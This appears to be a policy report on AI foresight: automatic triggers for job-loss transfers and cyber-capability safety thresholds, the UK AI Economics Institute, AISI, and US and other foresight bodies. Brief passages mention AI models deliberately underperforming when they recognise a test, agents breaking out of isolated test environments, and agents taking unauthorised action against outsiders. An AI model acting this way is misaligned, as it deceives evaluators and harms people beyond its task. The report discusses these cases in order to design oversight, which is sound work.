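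The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect automatic triggers to save money or target help better than legislators do. The advantage of triggers is certainty. Gruber told MIT News that Congress often decides at the last minute, or a week or two after benefits have expired, and that the uncertainty hurts workers. For AI, a trigger might also save time, because legislators would not first have to agree on what caused the job losses.

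### Should the trigger mention AI?

AI companies have proposed their own triggers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Anthropic prefers the overall unemployment rate as the measure, because it is familiar and governments measure it regularly. The company describes three tiers, with unemployment at about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks.

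Before a policy triggered by disruption from AI could take effect, someone would have to establish that AI caused the job losses, which economists have not managed to do even for young programmers. Help could be held up during a real crisis while experts argued about the cause. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares OpenAI's interest in industry-specific help to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme with eligibility rules so strict that they kept workers hurt by trade from getting benefits. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that a scheme for one group, such as radiologists, may help people who turn out not to need it.

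The cause of job losses still matters for deciding when to stop payments, because support suited to an ordinary recession might keep people waiting for jobs that AI has permanently removed. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. A sensible trigger would therefore start payments based on job losses alone, then require a review of their causes after, say, six months.

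Anthropic's thresholds deserve scrutiny because the company sells AI. It would support rules that slow displacement once disruption reaches its second tier, roughly the peak unemployment rate after the 2008 financial crisis. The 7% peak that the OBR costed for Britain is well below that. Anthropic also recommends some preparation at 5%, including wage insurance and training, but a government might reasonably consider stronger measures sooner.

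### Two draft triggers

The thresholds in these drafts are illustrative.

| Part | Jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Number of employees on UK payrolls, from monthly tax records | Complete attacks on a hardened simulated network, out of ten attempts |
| Threshold | 360,000 below the highest month of the past year | Three or more, by any model |
| Responsible office | Office for National Statistics confirms the figure and the Treasury acts | AISI confirms the result and the NCSC acts |
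| Prepared action | Transfers start with the next monthly payment | Operators of essential services complete an agreed list of defences within four months |
| Review | After six months, including the cause of the losses | When AISI changes the test |

A fall of 360,000 in the number of employees corresponds to a rise of about one percentage point in the unemployment rate. Payroll figures are better for this purpose than benefit claims because payroll figures also fall when employers stop hiring.

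Monthly payroll figures also arrive sooner than unemployment figures. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a month, its three-month average would be up by a full point in the fourth month, but the figures would come out about six weeks later. At £2 billion a month, a trigger that waited those five and a half months would cost £11 billion, and in the stress test starting the transfers immediately would have been better. Payroll figures would cross an equivalent threshold in the third month and come out about two weeks later, so the delay would cost £7 billion and the trigger would remain the better choice. However, statisticians often revise the first payroll figures, so a trigger based on them is more likely to fire by mistake.

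A triggered policy also has to work when the trigger is met. According to Anthropic, many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that buckled during the pandemic, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A plan for "transfers on a trigger" therefore has to include working software, tested payments and fraud checks. A law that only authorises payments would cause the delay the trigger was meant to avoid.

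The safety trigger's four-month deadline matches the low end of AISI's estimate of how far freely available models trail the leading ones in cyber skill. AISI's latest results would already have activated the trigger.

Some events should trigger a response the first time they happen. If an AI agent under test reaches a computer outside its test environment, for example, the laboratory could stop all similar tests until someone independent has checked the setup. That would hardly be excessive after the incidents of summer 2026.

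### False alarms and missed signals

Governments can misallocate resources by overreacting to fears of job losses, or leave workers without support by preparing too little, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

Under a rule devised by the economist Claudia Sahm, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had a nearly perfect record for past US recessions, but it gave a well-known false alarm in summer 2024. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, many of them immigrants, were looking for work.

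Even good indicators often give false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose mass displacement has a 5% chance of starting in any year, and the trigger fires in 90% of the years when it starts and 10% of the years when it doesn't. The trigger will then fire in 14% of years, and displacement will start in only about a third of those.

Acting on an alarm that is right only a third of the time could still be worthwhile. In the stress test, running transfers needlessly in Slow Burn costs £8 billion, and failing to run them in Transformation Economy costs £35 billion. Launching them therefore pays off on average if the chance of mass displacement is above 8 / (8 + 35), or about 19%, which is well below one in three.

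Requiring a second, equally good indicator to agree would cut the false alarms. If the two were independent, 81% of alarms would be correct, though the system would miss 19% of real cases instead of 10%. The average cost of mistakes would fall from about £940 million a year to £410 million. The true gain would be smaller because real indicators are not independent, as an ordinary recession moves payrolls, job adverts and benefit claims together. Each month spent waiting for the second indicator also costs money.

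Safety tests with few attempts can flag safe models and miss dangerous ones. If a test flags any model that succeeds at least three times in ten attempts, it would flag a model with a true success rate of 10% about 7% of the time. It would miss a model with a 50% success rate about 5% of the time, and one with a 30% success rate 38% of the time. AISI could reduce these errors by running more attempts when results are near the threshold. More attempts would not help if a model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, so the office responsible also needs the power to act when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

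A trigger can also fail because somebody changes the measurement, as the US Census Bureau did when it reworded its question on AI use. The rules should therefore specify the exact data series and who adjusts the threshold if the series changes.

### Reluctance to be bound

Ministers have reasons to avoid triggers even for policies they support. A trigger may fire just before an election or during a debt crisis, leaving the minister to fund a predecessor's promise. Official forecasts generally assume current law, so a permanent trigger adds expected spending to the budget at once, while emergency help that legislators will probably approve later is not counted until they do. The automatic version therefore looks more expensive even if the eventual cost is the same, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found.

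AI developers can easily weaken thresholds they set for themselves. In 2025 OpenAI revised the framework that sets its "Critical" level, allowing itself to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Competition makes this understandable, but it means a company can respond less strictly to crossing the same threshold when the pressure to release is strongest.

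Governments can't bind themselves completely, because a parliament can repeal any law, but they can make it more awkward to ignore a threshold for action. An independent office could announce that an indicator has crossed the threshold, and ministers could then have 30 days to take the prepared action or explain publicly why not, much as the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation strays too far from its target. This suits actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Cheap, reversible ones, such as warning hospitals to install security updates, can be fully automatic.

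Governments can make some preparations without waiting for a trigger. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a policy brief for an American workers' rights group, argues that they can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. That is right for repairs to benefit systems, which would be useful in any recession. The argument is weaker for large permanent spending, because the need for it depends on how many people lose their jobs.

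### Working faster

A foresight team can work out how often to update its evidence from the amount of error it will tolerate:

time between updates = doubling time × log₂(tolerated growth)

If officials can tolerate evidence on AI's abilities that is off by a factor of four, they need an update every 14 months when abilities double every seven months, and every eight months when abilities double every four months. An update doesn't require rewriting everything. The International AI Safety Report published an interim update between its annual editions, and the UK scenarios keep their three levels of AI capability in a separate annex, which the office could revise without changing the rest.

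AI can also write scenarios in minutes. OECD's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two of its staff did this for their own strategy meetings. They first mapped their organisation, the people and bodies it deals with, and outside factors that it cannot control, such as elections. This took about half the time they had. They then gave a chatbot seven prompts in turn:

1. Study the background.
2. List the organisation's main objectives.
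3. List changes among its partners that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List surprising political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes that could do the same.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories about the future.
6. Write two questions that each story raises for the organisation's strategy.
7. Put everything in a table.

OECD staff corrected the chatbot's mistakes after each answer and added their own evidence. They call this way of drafting scenarios experimental and unproven, and recommend it only for people who already know how to build scenarios. They consider the results good enough for informal discussion among colleagues, but not for official publication without a thorough review. They also think a chatbot's draft can't replace what people learn by building scenarios together.

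The method seems most useful for adapting existing scenarios. A local employment office could take the Transformation Economy scenario and ask what it would mean for a town where a bank's call centre is the largest employer. Asking a chatbot for 20 new national scenarios would be less useful, because all 20 would draw on the same model's assumptions.

Many foresight teams already use AI for parts of their work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, surveyed 167 practitioners from 55 countries in mid-2025, and two-thirds of them used AI. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. They cited saving time as a benefit more than any other, but those who used AI only for research and summaries reported a gain of just 10–15%.

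Respondents' most common doubt, mentioned by 30%, was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others worried about hidden reasoning and a bias towards English-language and Western sources. Respondents also found that AI struggled to spot unlikely developments, which is the main purpose of horizon scanning. Newer models may do this better, although AI's recent success in forecasting tournaments isn't evidence that they do.

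Governments may benefit less than companies from using AI in foresight. Only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the skills to do so, compared with 93% in the private sector. The respondents came from networks of foresight specialists and rated themselves, so the gap may partly reflect confidence rather than skill. But officials also face restrictions on putting confidential documents into AI tools, and without a department's plans, a chatbot will produce scenarios that could apply to any department. Only 27% of AI users across all sectors worked for organisations with formal ethical guidelines on its use.

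Faster writing would not have fixed the UK's delay. The Government Office for Science took about nine months from when it began gathering evidence to the date on the finished report, so cutting that time by 15% would have brought the report forward by about six weeks. Publication took another 15 months. The 2026 edition opens with the sentence "This is not a statement of policy". A department that accepts that the report is separate from policy could release the next edition, clearly dated, as soon as its experts have checked it.

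## Which institutions should do the work?

Britain's newest foresight body is the AI Economics Institute, which the government founded in June 2026 to study how firms adopt AI and how adoption affects output and jobs. Budget offices and AI testers both rely on assumptions about adoption and its effects, but neither specialises in them. Like the team that wrote the 2026 scenarios, the institute supplies evidence and leaves policy to ministers.

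### The AI Economics Institute

The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) jointly own the UK's AI Economics Institute, which has absorbed DSIT's Future of Work Unit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) calls it the first government-backed institute of its kind in the world. The institute's chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and former chief economist of the IMF, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A director and a chief economist will run it, with a staff of civil servants and outside specialists.

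The job of the UK's AI Economics Institute is to collect and analyse evidence on AI's economic effects in the UK, including regular indicators for other departments, and to build models and scenarios that connect AI's abilities and adoption to output, jobs, prices and the public finances. According to the institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the scenarios should cover different ways the economy might adjust as well as different speeds of adoption. That would fill a gap in the IMF's exercise, which varied only the speed.

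Part of the evidence work is helping the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to measure AI's economic effects accurately. In The Business Times' *UK economy may actually be much bigger after statistics overhaul*, James Benford of the ONS worries that official data may understate AI's effect at first and overstate it later. Suppose ten people produce £1 million of services a year, and two of them spend a year preparing customer records for an AI system. If statisticians don't count those records as output, the firm's measured output falls to £800,000. When the system raises output to £1.2 million the next year, measured output rises by 50%, although the real improvement is 20%.

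The institute's data could be its most distinctive asset. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI at work, and LinkedIn supplies data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use in the UK, but it doesn't commit them to sharing any particular dataset.

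Johnson wants to link company data with the tax authority's records, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. The article is unsigned and gives no original source for its interview. The tax authority knows how many people each firm employs and what it pays them, and AI companies know which firms use their tools.

The number of firms strongly affects how small a difference the institute could detect. Suppose that headcount at large firms typically varies by 10 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to AI. If the institute compared ten heavy users of AI with ten other firms, it could detect only differences larger than about 9 points, so 20 volunteer firms couldn't show a 5% cut in hiring. With 4,000 firms in each group, it could detect a difference of half a point. It would still have to allow for other differences between firms that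 adopt AI and firms that don't.

To cover thousands of firms, the institute needs to know which businesses pay for AI. Head Topics notes that the usage figures AI companies publish generally leave out business accounts. Johnson reportedly said the companies have not refused any data request so far. That is encouraging, though how encouraging depends on what the institute has asked for.

As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published any research, and its founding papers give no budget or number of staff. One early activity is a prize for adopting AI in ways that benefit workers, which was still open to entries when Johnson discussed it in Semana's *El nobel de economía, Simon Johnson, advierte sobre la IA*. The prize may turn up good ideas, but the firms that enter are hardly typical employers. Six months is a short time to judge a research body, but on most estimates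 the length of task that AI models can do doubles at least once in that time.

### The institute it copies

The government modelled the new body on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded inside DSIT in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and receives roughly £60 million a year in public funding. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and several of its senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

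AISI can hire such people because it pays more than the civil service normally does. In 2025 it advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay several times as much, so AISI has to rely partly on people who want to do public work or to see every company's models rather than just one company's.

AISI influences decisions because it has results that ministers cannot get elsewhere. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, used its estimate of how fast AI's cyber skills were doubling to warn companies in April 2026. However, AISI cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release, and even a willing developer may be unable to give it access. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that no non-American should have access to Anthropic's latest models. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* reported that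 AISI lost access as a result. The order probably explains why ITPro later wrote that the institute had "once again" received models before release.

The AI Economics Institute has a similar weakness. Its four AI company partners are all American, so a dispute between governments over trade or data could interrupt its access to their figures even if the companies wanted to help.

### Should one institute cover both?

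There are good reasons to keep the two institutes apart. AISI handles secret information about attacks, while economists need to publish their methods so that others can check them. Their staff also have different skills. A body that wants AI to spread may find it awkward to announce that AI is dangerous. The United States faced a similar conflict with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it in 1974.

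Each institute may report an average that makes sense by itself but misleads when combined with the others' averages. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth and brings a 20% yearly chance of a serious attack, while slow progress adds 0.2 points and brings a 2% chance. The economists would report 0.5 points and the security testers 11%. A treasury that combined these averages would plan for moderate growth and moderate danger, which occur in neither case. If progress were fast, the treasury would hold about half the reserves it needed.

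The prospectus partly deals with this. It commits the economists to working on scenarios with AISI, the Government Office for Science and the Bank of England. But its questions about risk concern Britain's dependence on foreign chips, energy, skills and supply chains. They do not cover how cyberattacks or a restriction on dangerous models would affect growth, and AISI has no brief for economists to study that either.

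The two institutes could probably coordinate without merging. They could use the same capability assumptions, update them on the same day, and publish at least one joint scenario a year in which an attack interrupts AI adoption. AISI would describe the attack and the economists would estimate its cost.

### The dispersed American arrangement

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Economics Institute. Several bodies share the work, and they answer to different people.

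| Body | Where it sits | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce Hub | Labor Department | Jobs data, mostly from companies |
| Congressional Budget Office | Congress | Growth, taxes and debt |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Tests of AI models |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense Department | Advanced AI and the armed forces |
| Super Intelligence Task Force | Justice Department | Prosecutions and misuse of AI |
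| Super Intelligence Force | White House | Coordination and a report on AI risk |

Congress required the defence secretary by law to set up the defence committee by 1 April 2026, with some of the country's most senior officers as members (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*). The Justice Department announced its own group in November, partly to act as the department's main contact with the White House force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

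Spreading the work across institutions protects some of the analysis. The president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, but he had no such power over the Congressional Budget Office, whose director is appointed by congressional leaders. If one body gets AI wrong, another may notice, but no one has the job of combining their results.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump told it to keep America in the lead and improve the lives of all Americans. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role.

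The White House released few details of the charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing other press reports, lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water. The force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government, and what harm excessive regulation might do. Its report goes to Trump and his chief of staff.

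The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the 120 days end on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force also used that meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of hacks and other incidents.

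On 3 December the force met six companies that had signed the White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that January date.

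The dates make the accord easier to check. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. American finance had this problem before the Enron scandal. After the scandal, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to financial regulation as a model, and audits there are backed by law.

The commissioned report's three subjects do not include jobs or productivity. Unless the force's own report covers them, the United States will separate economics from safety more than Britain does. The force also may not last. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

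### Three older designs

Singapore put its foresight unit close to decision-makers. Its defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, the prime minister's office took up the method in the 1990s, and the government created the Centre for Strategic Futures within that office in 2009. The centre writes national scenarios, trains officials from other ministries and searches for early signs of change. Ministries use the scenarios in their own planning, and officials who have worked at the centre carry its methods into later jobs.

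The evidence that scenario planning changed decisions in Singapore comes mainly from officials who took part, and the government publishes only part of the work. In a 1997 scenario called "Hotel Singapore", citizens treated the country as a place to stay while it suited them. The government began a large public consultation on national belonging the same year. The timing is consistent with the scenario having influenced that decision, but ministers were already worried about emigration. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so a planning unit there can expect its sponsors to still be in office when the problems it warns about arrive.

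Finland gave the job to a parliamentary committee. The Committee for the Future began as a temporary body in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. It has 17 members from across the parties. Once in each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Ministries also publish reviews of future issues before elections, when parties are about to negotiate a programme for government.

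Finland's Committee for the Future obliges the prime minister to answer in public, which few foresight bodies can do. However, the committee seldom handles legislation, and it is hard to name a Finnish law that exists because of its work. Its four-year reporting cycle also suits slow-changing subjects such as ageing and forests better than AI. If AI's abilities double every seven months, they grow more than a hundredfold between one report and the next.

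The US Office of Technology Assessment had the closest link to lawmaking. Congress created it in 1972 to advise on the effects of new technologies, under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. When a committee asked for a study, the office convened a panel of experts and interested groups, and published a range of options without recommending any. It had about 200 people and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself.

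A 1983 study by the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Lawmakers had heard plenty of other evidence by then, but the office's findings featured in the debate. The link between analysis and law is clearer in this case than in Singapore or Finland.

In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office. Critics complained that its reports, which often took a year or two, came too late to inform votes. Supporters thought the new majority disliked some of the findings. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but that law did not keep it open, and its bipartisan board helped only while both parties wanted the work.

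### A pandemic foreseen

Britain had expected a pandemic for years but was badly prepared when one came. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, examined why in its first report, published in July 2024.

The government had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks. Its 2017 public risk register estimated that a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Planners had imagined a flu pandemic in detail but treated a new infectious disease as a small outbreak. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people.

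The inquiry found that the main plan dated from 2011, dealt only with flu, and focused more on coping with deaths than on preventing the spread. In February 2016, officials simulated a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. That October, Exercise Cygnus simulated severe flu and produced 22 recommendations, of which the government had completed only eight by June 2020. Some of the staff who might have completed the rest had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

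It was also hard to tell who was responsible. Hallett described the system of committees and agencies as a labyrinth. The health department led on pandemics, although a pandemic also closes schools, courts and businesses. She recommended that the Cabinet Office take over planning for emergencies that affect the whole of society. She also called for a national exercise at least every three years with published findings, outside teams to challenge official advice, and an independent body, established by law, to oversee preparation.

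AI shows some of the same symptoms. In March 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI agents could break out of isolated environments. That summer, agents in its own tests took unauthorised action against outsiders. Officials who have prepared for a criminal using AI to make a virus may have no plan for a laboratory accident in which the attacker is an AI agent. A serious AI incident could also affect hospitals, banks and tax revenue on the same day, so a single lead department would be poorly suited to handle it.

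Finance ministries report the same gap between seeing a risk and acting on it. In Global Government Forum's *Future of the finance ministry* (2026), ten senior finance officials from around the world described how they are expanding horizon scanning. One said the next challenge was to make sure policies reflect the risks that scanning identifies. A government could start by publishing what each exercise recommended, who has to do it, and by when.

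### How the designs compare

| Body | Independence | Access to AI firms | Speed | Publication | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economics Institute | Inside two departments | Voluntary | Untested | Selected analysis | Nobody |
| AI Security Institute | Inside one department | Voluntary, often before release | Fast on new models, months for new tests | Many results, some after a delay | Nobody |
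| Super Intelligence Force | Led by the president's appointees | Direct, through a voluntary accord | 120 days | Report to the president | Nobody outside the White House |
| Singapore's centre | Inside the prime minister's office | Not part of its design | Continuous | Partial | Ministries, in their planning |
| Finland's committee | Parliament, all main parties | Can invite witnesses | Four-year cycle | Mostly public | The government |
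| Office of Technology Assessment | Two-party board in Congress | Through expert panels | One to two years | Mostly public | Nobody, though committees asked for the work |

Bodies close to ministers tend to be faster and better informed, but they can say less in public. The AI Economics Institute will publish "selected analysis", and government priorities will shape its research. Selective publication is understandable for an institute that handles companies' confidential data, but it also allows a minister to withhold an awkward result.

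The institute's owners also have a stake in what it finds. In June 2026 Reeves said she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). She cited the OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035. The Office for Budget Responsibility's central estimate of 0.2 points would give less than half that output, about £64 billion at today's prices. John Healey has since replaced Reeves as chancellor. A Treasury institute might find it uncomfortable to tell either of them that the lower figure was right.

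The Office for Budget Responsibility can do so because an act of Parliament gives it discretion over its forecasts and requires it to publish them. The AI Economics Institute doesn't need the same status for all its work. It could commit to publishing its indicators on fixed dates and its scenarios within, say, three months of completion, and let ministers object afterwards. The Treasury could also promise a written reply to each scenario, much as the Finnish government must give parliament a report.

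Staff may be the scarcest resource. Two months into the Covid pandemic, nearly a third of the working papers from America's National Bureau of Economic Research were about it. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* finds that AI's share of papers is still modest three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and that expertise in AI economics is moving out of universities. The new institute will therefore have to recruit from a small group of experts, some of whom already work for AI companies or hope to.

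### When the firms supply the data

Capture happens when a public body comes to share the outlook of the firms it studies, which can happen without bribery or threats. Suppose an institute finds that one company's product has cut junior hiring by 12%. That company provides half of the institute's usage data under an agreement up for renewal in March, and two of the researchers used to work there. The director might sincerely decide that the result needs another six months of checking.

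AI companies also produce their own analysis. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle discusses Anthropic's scenarios, in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. In the fastest, the economy would double in under five years, with unemployment at 12%. Coyle points out that such studies concentrate on how much AI could produce and seldom cover what people would want from it. The scenarios may be made in good faith, but if a finance ministry starts from them because nobody else has the data to write alternatives, the company will have chosen the range of futures that officials consider.

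The American force has a related problem with its leadership. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that manages more than $45 billion and invests in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. People with this background understand the industry, which is why governments want them, but they may also share its view of which risks are serious.

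The British institute's chair, Johnson, is unlikely to repeat AI companies' claims uncritically, which gives the institute some protection against their influence. *Power and Progress* (2023), which he wrote with Acemoglu, argued that companies were steering AI towards replacing workers, and he told Semana that societies need a more democratic say in the technology's direction. Critics might reasonably worry that he is biased against the companies. His views are a weak safeguard in any case, because he will eventually leave.

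Written rules would last longer. The institute could agree with each company, before any data arrive, that the institute alone decides what to publish. The company would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out trade secrets, and outside experts should judge any disagreement. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show why this matters. The institute could also publicly list every data request that a company refuses, which would put mild pressure on companies to agree. When Hogarth took charge of AISI's predecessor, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. Both institutes could require the same of all their senior staff.

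Britain could also avoid depending on voluntary disclosure, because the ONS has legal powers to require information from businesses for official statistics. It could collect basic facts, such as the number of business customers in each industry and how much they use AI, and the institute could analyse them. Foreign companies might contest this, and a company under compulsion would probably be less willing to talk frankly about what its executives are planning. The institute would therefore want both the compulsory figures and the voluntary conversations, and would still have the figures if the conversations stopped.

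### Countries without an institute of their own

Most governments can't afford an AISI, and a small country would struggle to get access to unreleased models even if it could afford one. One finance official from a smaller economy told Global Government Forum, "We are very dependent on the situation of others." Another called the overhead of international engagement "astronomical". Microsoft, which sells AI to governments, was a partner in the Forum's study, but these complaints seem genuine.

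International bodies have already done much of the expensive work. The International AI Safety Report is free, and the OECD's productivity estimates cover many countries. The OECD also runs a Government Foresight Community, where officials can learn methods from colleagues who have used them. A finance ministry could ask the IMF to include an AI scenario in its regular review of the country's economy, which would take a few weeks of the ministry's staff time. The international network of AI safety institutes, formed in 2024, includes Kenya and Singapore as well as larger countries.

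A team of two or three people could then adapt this material. They might work out what each British scenario would mean for a country that earns much of its foreign income from call centres. In the Transformation Economy scenario, companies abroad would automate that work quickly, and the country would lose the jobs while the gains went elsewhere. Neighbouring countries with similar economies could share one team.

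International bodies are least able to supply local data. The OECD team's estimate of AI use by Indian firms, for example, was less than a hundredth of what informal surveys suggested. A small survey is enough to tell such figures apart. If the true share is about 10%, a random sample of 900 firms will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of it, so a statistics office could add two or three questions to a business survey it already runs.
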